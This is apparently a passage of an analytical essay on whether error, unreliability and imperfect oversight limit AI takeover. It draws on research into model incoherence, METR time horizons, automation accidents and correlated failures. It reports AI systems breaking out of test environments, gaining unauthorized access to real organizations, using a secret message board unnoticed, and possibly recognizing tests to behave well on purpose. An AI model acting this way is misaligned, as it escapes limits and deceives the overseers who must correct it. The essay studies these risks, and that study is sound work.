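The founder of an AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. That is a return of about 5 percent a day. According to Astral Codex Ten, people can find profitable bets too, but each takes hours of work, and they can stake only a few thousand dollars before the odds adjust. An AI can look for such bets in hundreds of markets every week. The founder did not expect to repeat his gains, because his system had already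 taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

So this method works only when an actor can make many separate bets and no single loss is ruinous. Trading, advertising, fraud and searching for weaknesses in software can all meet those conditions. An open attempt to seize power usually doesn't, because failure may end the actor's chance to try again.

### Which goals need a long forecast

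The plots that Elkus criticizes would need a great deal of foresight. To set Western governments against one another and then exploit quarrels in Beijing, an AI would have to predict how rival politicians would react to future events and to one another's reactions. It could adjust its plan, but it could make few visible corrections if the plot had to stay secret. Determining what a society will believe in fifty years would be harder still, unless the AI stayed in control and kept intervening.

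Gaining money, computing power or access to other people's systems takes much less foresight. Each step brings quick results, the actor can drop whatever fails, and the gains are useful for almost any later plan. An AI could become very powerful this way without planning more than a few weeks ahead. Destruction may take even less foresight, since someone who wants a power grid to fail doesn't care which towns lose power first.

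People also rely on feedback to control AI, correcting a system after they see it do something wrong. That works as long as they notice the mistake while they can still reverse it. If a government reviews its rules once a year and an AI changes its methods every hour, the AI could stay ahead of the government even if both were equally bad at predicting the next decade.

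## The errors AI systems make themselves

An AI that changes its methods every hour gains little if half the changes are mistakes. Machines don't get tired or fear their superiors, but current systems still make many mistakes. Researchers have begun to measure these mistakes and to ask whether they become rarer, or only change in kind, as systems become more capable.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

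In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested, in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. If so, a superintelligence might be less like a mastermind and more like a brilliant person who can't finish anything. He and others later tested the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their error into two parts:

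error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but its average is exactly right, so all of its error is variance. The researchers call the inconsistent share error-incoherence:

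error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

with both parts added up over all the questions. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Hägele and colleagues reason that a system pursuing the wrong goal would make consistent errors, while a "hot mess" would make inconsistent ones.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally running each question at least 30 times. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. In others, the models repaired real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests the code passed. Other questions tested for dangerous tendencies, such as resisting disconnection. When Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection in its own words, its answer differed in nearly every run.

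### Longer reasoning and larger models

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. This held for every task and every leading model in the study. Harder questions call for more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but inconsistency made up a much larger share of their errors.

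That comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because an early wrong turn may make a run both longer and more erratic. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias much faster than variance. They infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

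The paper also includes a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay. One group of people ranked AI models, other living things, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. In every category, the entities that seemed more intelligent seemed less coherent. This is plausible for organizations, since Williamson's control loss grows with each layer of management. But the survey measured impressions, and a simple thing like a thermostat looks more coherent than an engineer because it does only one thing.

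Averaging a model's answers is an easy way to remove some of the inconsistency. The researchers had o4-mini answer each question in a science set 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model's error is half bias and half variance, averaging ten answers cuts error-incoherence from 50 percent to about 9 percent and nearly halves the total error. This works for questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

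### What the paper leaves open

The LessWrong writer RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. It measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Error-incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 percent, although the larger model's total error is 95 percent smaller. RobertM also points out that a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to everything, is perfectly coherent by this measure.

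He also objects to treating bias as a stand-in for misalignment. A small model that always gets a sum wrong lacks the ability to do it, and its error is not evidence about its goals. He also complains that the paper largely ignores deception. A system that hid its aims would give good, consistent answers on tests like these until it had a reason not to.

One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of these points. The paper had studied whether errors are consistent from one run to the next, not within a run. This difference matters for takeover scenarios because a system that adopted a new goal on each run, then pursued it doggedly for a month, would score as highly incoherent but could still be very dangerous. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligence, and the paper now uses the narrower term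 "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments fit more than one conclusion. The experiments are also limited because they tested models from 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Developers have since worked hard to make models keep to a task for longer. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay predicted this, arguing that incoherent AIs would struggle both to take over the world and to compete with coherent AIs, so the market would favor the coherent ones.

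### Tasks as long as a working week

The best-known measure of how long AI can keep to a task comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. It measures difficulty by how long people take, and the agent is usually several times faster.

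In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026. By then the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with a long-run average of about seven months.

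The growth has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

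The trend is better established than any single number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

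### From half the time to nearly always

A 50 percent success rate is too low for work where failure is dangerous, such as designing bridges. At 80 percent reliability, GPT-5's time horizon was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

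A simple model gives an idea of how demanding high reliability is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing then halves with every additional 50% time horizon. For a task of length t and a horizon of h,

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

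An agent with a 24-hour horizon would succeed at a 48-hour task a quarter of the time and at a 240-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. It would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

This constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data well but doesn't quite match the 80% figures. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Later researchers got a better fit by raising t/h to a power κ below 1, so that the risk of failing appears to decline as a task goes on. Estimates of κ for leading models range from 0.6 to 0.9. Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in 2026, as Zhao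 recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

The change has a large effect at both ends. These are the longest tasks that an agent with a 24-hour horizon could do at each level of reliability:

| Reliability | Constant risk of failure | Declining risk (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

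If the risk declines, the agent is less reliable on short tasks but more reliable on very long ones. It would finish the ten-day task about 3 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

One plausible reason the risk might decline is that agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that has been working for hours has probably understood the problem and may have built tests that catch its own slips. METR's researchers saw signs of this in records of failed runs, where newer models adapted to mistakes, whereas an older model had repeated its mistakes. Recovery would also lengthen the horizon even if the risk of failure stayed constant. If an agent learned to fix nine out of ten of the mistakes that now ruin its work, its horizon would be ten times longer, rising from 21 minutes to three and a half hours.

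But the risk of failure may only appear to decline. Suppose half of the tasks suit an agent and half are nearly hopeless for it. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails almost all of the hopeless ones, and its remaining successes come from the tasks that suit it. Its risk of failure then seems to fall with length, even though the risk is constant within each task. Zhao proves that the horizon curves alone can't distinguish this from a real decline, and that they are even compatible with a risk that rises during a task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy only on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The models did those steps less accurately in the longer version every time, and the largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of material they had to search. So it isn't safe to assume that an agent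 becomes more reliable as a task goes on.

### Failing the same way every time

METR's data also indicate how erratic AI failures are. GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about one and a half to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the runs in 83% of sets of repeated runs across METR's data all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

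By the hot mess formula, GPT-5's error-incoherence on these tasks was surprisingly low, at roughly 17 percent if it passed the mixed tasks about half the time. When each failure counts as an error of 1, a task that the model always fails adds 1 to the total, all of it bias. A task that it passes half the time adds 0.5, half of which is variance. This gives an error-incoherence of roughly 0.25/1.5. By this rough calculation, most of GPT-5's failures were consistent because the tasks were beyond its abilities, not because it had a different goal, which supports RobertM's objection to equating bias with misalignment.

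Inconsistent failures are much easier to fix, as long as someone can recognize a success. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, and a reliable check can then identify the success. Repetition doesn't help with the third of tasks on which GPT-5 always failed, but a more capable model, a different method or a hint might.

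### Work that can be checked and work that can't

In late 2026 AI was most reliable where a computer could check the result. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs would have taken mathematicians far longer than a week, and a single uncorrected error would have invalidated either one. Williams adds that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. METR (2026) judged, from observations made in September, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than the company's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

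Models performed much worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, though, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below its standard. In June METR had seen Claude Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions in hard tasks and focus on poorly chosen measures of success in an open-ended research task. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

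AI companies' own records support this. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such records to estimate 80% horizons for real work, meaning how long a task would take a person if agents complete it 80 percent of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

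Naam's figures are a useful corrective, but they may understate what the agents can do, because researchers don't check beforehand that every request is possible. If a fifth of the requests can't be carried out as written, even a flawless agent can complete at most 80 percent.

An AI can misinform itself even if it has no frightened subordinates to mislead it. Language models sometimes make up an answer when they lack the correct one, which researchers call hallucination. Suppose a model answered 70 percent of the questions on a test correctly, made up wrong answers to 18 percent, and declined to answer the other 12 percent. About a fifth of the answers it gave would be false.

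False answers are more worrying in research, where a reader may not be able to tell a guess from a finding. If a superintelligence relied on copies of itself for research and did not check their reports, false answers could mislead it, much as false harvest figures misled Mao.

### Long plots and sudden accidents

An erratic AI is poorly suited to carrying out a long secret plan. Suppose a takeover required the equivalent of 1,000 hours of skilled human work with no fatal mistake, and an AI with a 40-hour horizon attempted it. Its chance of success would be about one in 34 million under the constant-hazard model, and about one in 700 with the declining risk in the table above. Neither figure is a forecast, since METR's tasks are mostly software and nobody knows how many hours a takeover would need. The two figures also differ too much to rely on either. This protection could also be brief.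 If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would reach 1,000 hours in about 17 months, and both models would then give a one in two chance of success.

Secrecy also makes it harder to try again, because a plotter can't withdraw a message that has already alarmed someone. An AI could still practice some parts of a plot in private, such as breaking into a copy of a computer system, and discard whatever failed. It couldn't test in the same way whether it can persuade an official or whether an accomplice will talk, and current models are weakest at these kinds of judgment.

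Hägele and colleagues expect failures of capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post on the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such accidents require no plan or accomplices, and they are hard to find in testing. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time. If a company then ran the model a million times a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day.

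Greater capability would not necessarily remove the danger from consistent errors either. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's failure to do what its training rewarded and the designers' failure to reward what they wanted. They worry that, when designers specify the objective badly, the second kind will dominate as models improve, because variance and the first kind both shrink. A very capable system would then make few mistakes of its own but reliably pursue a goal its designers had specified wrongly.

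## Where failures go when machines take over from people

When machines took over from people, total harm fell sharply in some industries, but in others failures moved and the new ones were hard to see coming. Barry Watts expected military technology that suppressed friction in one area to increase it in others, and people often say that automation in general only moves failures. If that were always true, an AI system would gain little control by replacing unreliable people with machines.

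### The jobs nobody could automate

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to replace them with machines. But designers also make mistakes, and these become part of the machine. The designers also leave the operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks.

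The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm a designer's mistake can do. Software on the plane pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Operators of automated systems usually have to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm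 is broken.

Taking over is harder still. Skills fade without practice, and the machine tends to hand over when something unusual has already happened, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

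Bainbridge's most fundamental objection is that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. That person can't follow the computer's work as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", and it would be even harder with a superintelligence.

### Good advice, bad advice and lost practice

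A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how readily people accept bad advice from a machine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The wrong suggestions may have come with harder images, which would explain part of the drop.

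A trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 44 doctors to receive AI advice with or without planted errors. All of them had taken a course on using AI. The doctors who received wrong advice in half their cases scored 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with 85 percent for the others, so the training did not fully protect them.

People can also trust a machine too little. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. We would expect this if people often can't tell which advice to reject.

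There is also some evidence that people's skills fade when they rely on machines. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not an experiment, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a clinic might still find more growths by using AI all the time, but it would find fewer than before whenever the system was down.

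Bainbridge suggested remedies for these problems. Machines should fail obviously, because a system that quietly compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. Operators should run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. The last suggestion is the most relevant to advanced AI and probably the hardest to follow, since a company that slows its AI to a human pace gives up much of what it paid for.

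Lost skills also affect how much control people could take back later. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people could gradually hand over decisions until they have no real influence over the future. They stress that handing over decisions isn't enough to cause this, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the machines. But those means include people who still know how to do the work. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the most spending on training.

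### Ten failures a day or one every three years

Automation can also change how failures are distributed over time. Suppose a thousand people each fail at their work on 1 percent of days, independently. About ten will fail each day, and their colleagues can usually cover for them. The chance that all thousand fail on the same day is one in 10^2000. Suppose a thousand copies of a program then replace them, and the copies work perfectly except on one day in a thousand, when they all fail together. The average falls from ten failures a day to one, but all the work stops about once every three years.

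Whether this is an improvement depends on how fast harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If harm is proportional to that number, the copies do a tenth as much harm as the people. If harm grows with the square of the number, twice as many failures on one day are four times as bad. The people then cause about 110 units of harm a day on average (10² for the mean, plus about 10 for the variation around it), and the copies cause 1,000 (0.001 × 1,000²). The two are about equal if harm grows with the number of failures raised to the power 1.5. The power is probably lower than that for a fleet of taxis and higher for hospitals, since patients can go elsewhere when one hospital closes but not when they all do.

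In a correlated failure, many systems fail at the same time for the same reason. This happened on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software try to read a 21st input when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

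CrowdStrike had an automatic check for such updates, but a bug in the check let the faulty file through. The company had also been sending these updates to all its customers at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It has since released them in stages. If a company first tries an update on ten of a thousand computers, a fatal error stops only those ten. But the other 990 wait longer for protection, and a successful attack could also hit many computers at once.

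Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated in this way if essential institutions depend on the same AI models. Buying models from several companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

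Some of the agreement among models' wrong answers probably comes from the questions, since certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone and answer keys contain mistakes. People make correlated errors too. American analysts and the Kremlin both expected Kyiv to fall quickly in 2022, and no thousand workers are truly independent of one another. But a software update can introduce the same error into every copy of a model at once, and a thousand people seldom all start making the same mistake together.

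AIs that share mistakes are also worse at checking each other's work. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10 percent of cases. If a second model independently catches nine out of ten of these, 1 percent of cases end up with an undetected mistake. If the second model shares the misconception behind 60 percent of the mistakes, at least 6 percent of cases do. A superintelligence that checked its work with copies of itself would be the extreme case, especially if it tended to make the same errors each time. It could reduce the problem by training the copies differently or using other kinds of check, such as a formal proof or a physical test. People can use these remedies too, although they cost more than running the same model twice.

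### Accidents nobody planned for

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have disastrous accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators can't see, and they are so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Sooner or later, small faults will combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system works, not because they are common.

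Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted. Perrow concluded that adding safety devices can make things worse, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead someone.

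Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. They studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which had both of Perrow's properties and still had very few disasters. The staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. The organizations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one much-repeated story, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might suck it in. The carrier sent its incoming planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day the commander praised the sailor in front of the crew.

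The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more close calls than the optimists would have predicted. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota saw something, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off, but an officer stopped them on the runway.

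None of these close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion, so defenders of high-reliability theory can count the same history as a success. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test because nobody has a good way to measure how complex or tightly coupled a system is. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was a more ordinary failure of management. A valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also misread the signs, but no one passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

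Air travel is probably the best evidence against Perrow's pessimism. Airliners have become more complex and more automated, while the rate of fatal accidents has fallen to a small fraction of what it was in the 1970s. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators investigated crashes and near misses and shared what they learned. They could do this because millions of flights a year produce plenty of small failures to study, few of which kill anyone. The method works much less well for a failure that is rare, affects everything at once and isn't preceded by smaller ones. By Perrow's standards, thousands of AI agents acting within seconds on the same computer systems would be tightly coupled. His argument implies slowing them down and separating them, rather than only adding alarms.

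### When the total harm falls

When automation shifts failures from people to machines, the total number need not stay roughly the same. Driverless cars are a good test because many people can count their crashes. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million miles of driving without a human driver and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

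Waymo's driverless cars still fail, sometimes in ways that few people would. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It said that nobody had been hurt. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a fault it could not yet fix.

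These failures would have to be far worse to cancel out the benefit. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, Waymo's figures imply that its robotaxis would have about 180. New kinds of failure would need to cause another 820 to match the human total. The comparison comes from Waymo itself, though, and is weak evidence about deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce only about three, too few for a confident comparison. An average over past miles also can't include a fleet-wide failure that hasn't happened yet.

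When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. According to Waymo, the cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and so many asked at once that the staff fell behind. This resembles the problem Bainbridge described, because the operators had an easy job until many cars needed them at the same moment. The cars did little harm because they could stop. Bainbridge distinguished processes that can be shut down with little loss from those that someone has to keep stable, such as a plane in flight; a car on a freeway is somewhere in between.

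Shared software can make many cars fail in the same way, but it also lets them all improve at once. A correction to Waymo's software can reach every car, whereas when one human driver learns not to enter a closed lane, other drivers learn nothing from it. An AI system running as many copies could improve in the same way, which would be useful if its goals were good. If it were misaligned, each failure that did not stop it could help all its copies avoid the next one.

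### The people in charge

California could suspend the freeway rides because officials saw what the cars were doing and had the authority to stop them. Overseers don't always see a danger and stop it in time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines and planes, had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the plane. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

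AI developers have made mistakes of this kind too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computers during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed a set of records containing the fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering material for METR.

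Anthropic then searched 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person reading one of those a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would have needed about 77 years. Bainbridge's impossible task therefore already exists, and Anthropic handled it by using its AI to check its AI. The second search found all four known cases and no others as serious. This is good evidence that the search could recognize this kind of incident, but weaker evidence about any kind that Claude tends to overlook.

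In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, staff set everything up as they intended, with internet access left on. This was their normal practice at the time but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

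OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) adds that the models had been using a secret message board inside OpenAI, which the company did not notice for months. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. He points out that testing a dangerous model means running it, so testing models first and releasing only the safe ones does not remove the risk. Several of these accidents happened during safety tests, as Perrow might have predicted.

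Weeks after that attack, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that OpenAI gave areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together. Specialists who work closely with the people building a model may spot a problem sooner, but they may find it harder to object to a release their colleagues want.

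### How well outsiders can check

Outside reviewers could catch what a company misses. In its August 2026 report on the dangers of its own models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

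This reassurance expires as the models improve. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, although it did neither. A deeper investigation looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the removal means that readers have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

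Anthropic has been fairly open about its failings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other admissions, including AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These lists are a poor way to compare developers, because a company that looks for its mistakes and publishes them will appear worse than one that doesn't.

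Anthropic told Congress that the faulty setup explained the hacking incidents better than bad goals in the model did, but later withdrew from that position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded to some of the criticism, accepting that Anthropic could have handled this and some other matters better. He also argued that its costly safety measures, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons, far outweighed its mistakes.

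### Weakness as an opening

Adam Elkus complained that in takeover stories human greed and unreason always help the machine and never hinder it. It would also be a mistake to count only the ways they hinder it. Inattention can wreck a ruler's plan, but it can also let a misaligned system keep running. If such a system only needed a few overseers to miss something, it would not have to manage a whole society of unreliable people. It might also mislead staff or take advantage of their trust. The experiments with doctors suggest that even trained people often accept a confident wrong answer.

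Having several safeguards helps as long as they don't share a weakness. Suppose five checks on a model each miss a dangerous tendency 20 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, all five miss it once in 3,125 cases (0.2^5). But suppose all five rely on the model not realizing it is being tested, and there is a 5 percent chance it does realize and behaves well on purpose. The chance that all five miss the tendency is then about one in 20, more than 150 times as high. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

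People catch some mistakes that no procedure anticipates, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, so removing them from oversight would eliminate one source of failure but create another. They can catch such mistakes only if they have enough time and understanding to form their own judgment. A tired employee approving the thousandth routine request of the day adds hardly any protection.

### Whether those in power will cope

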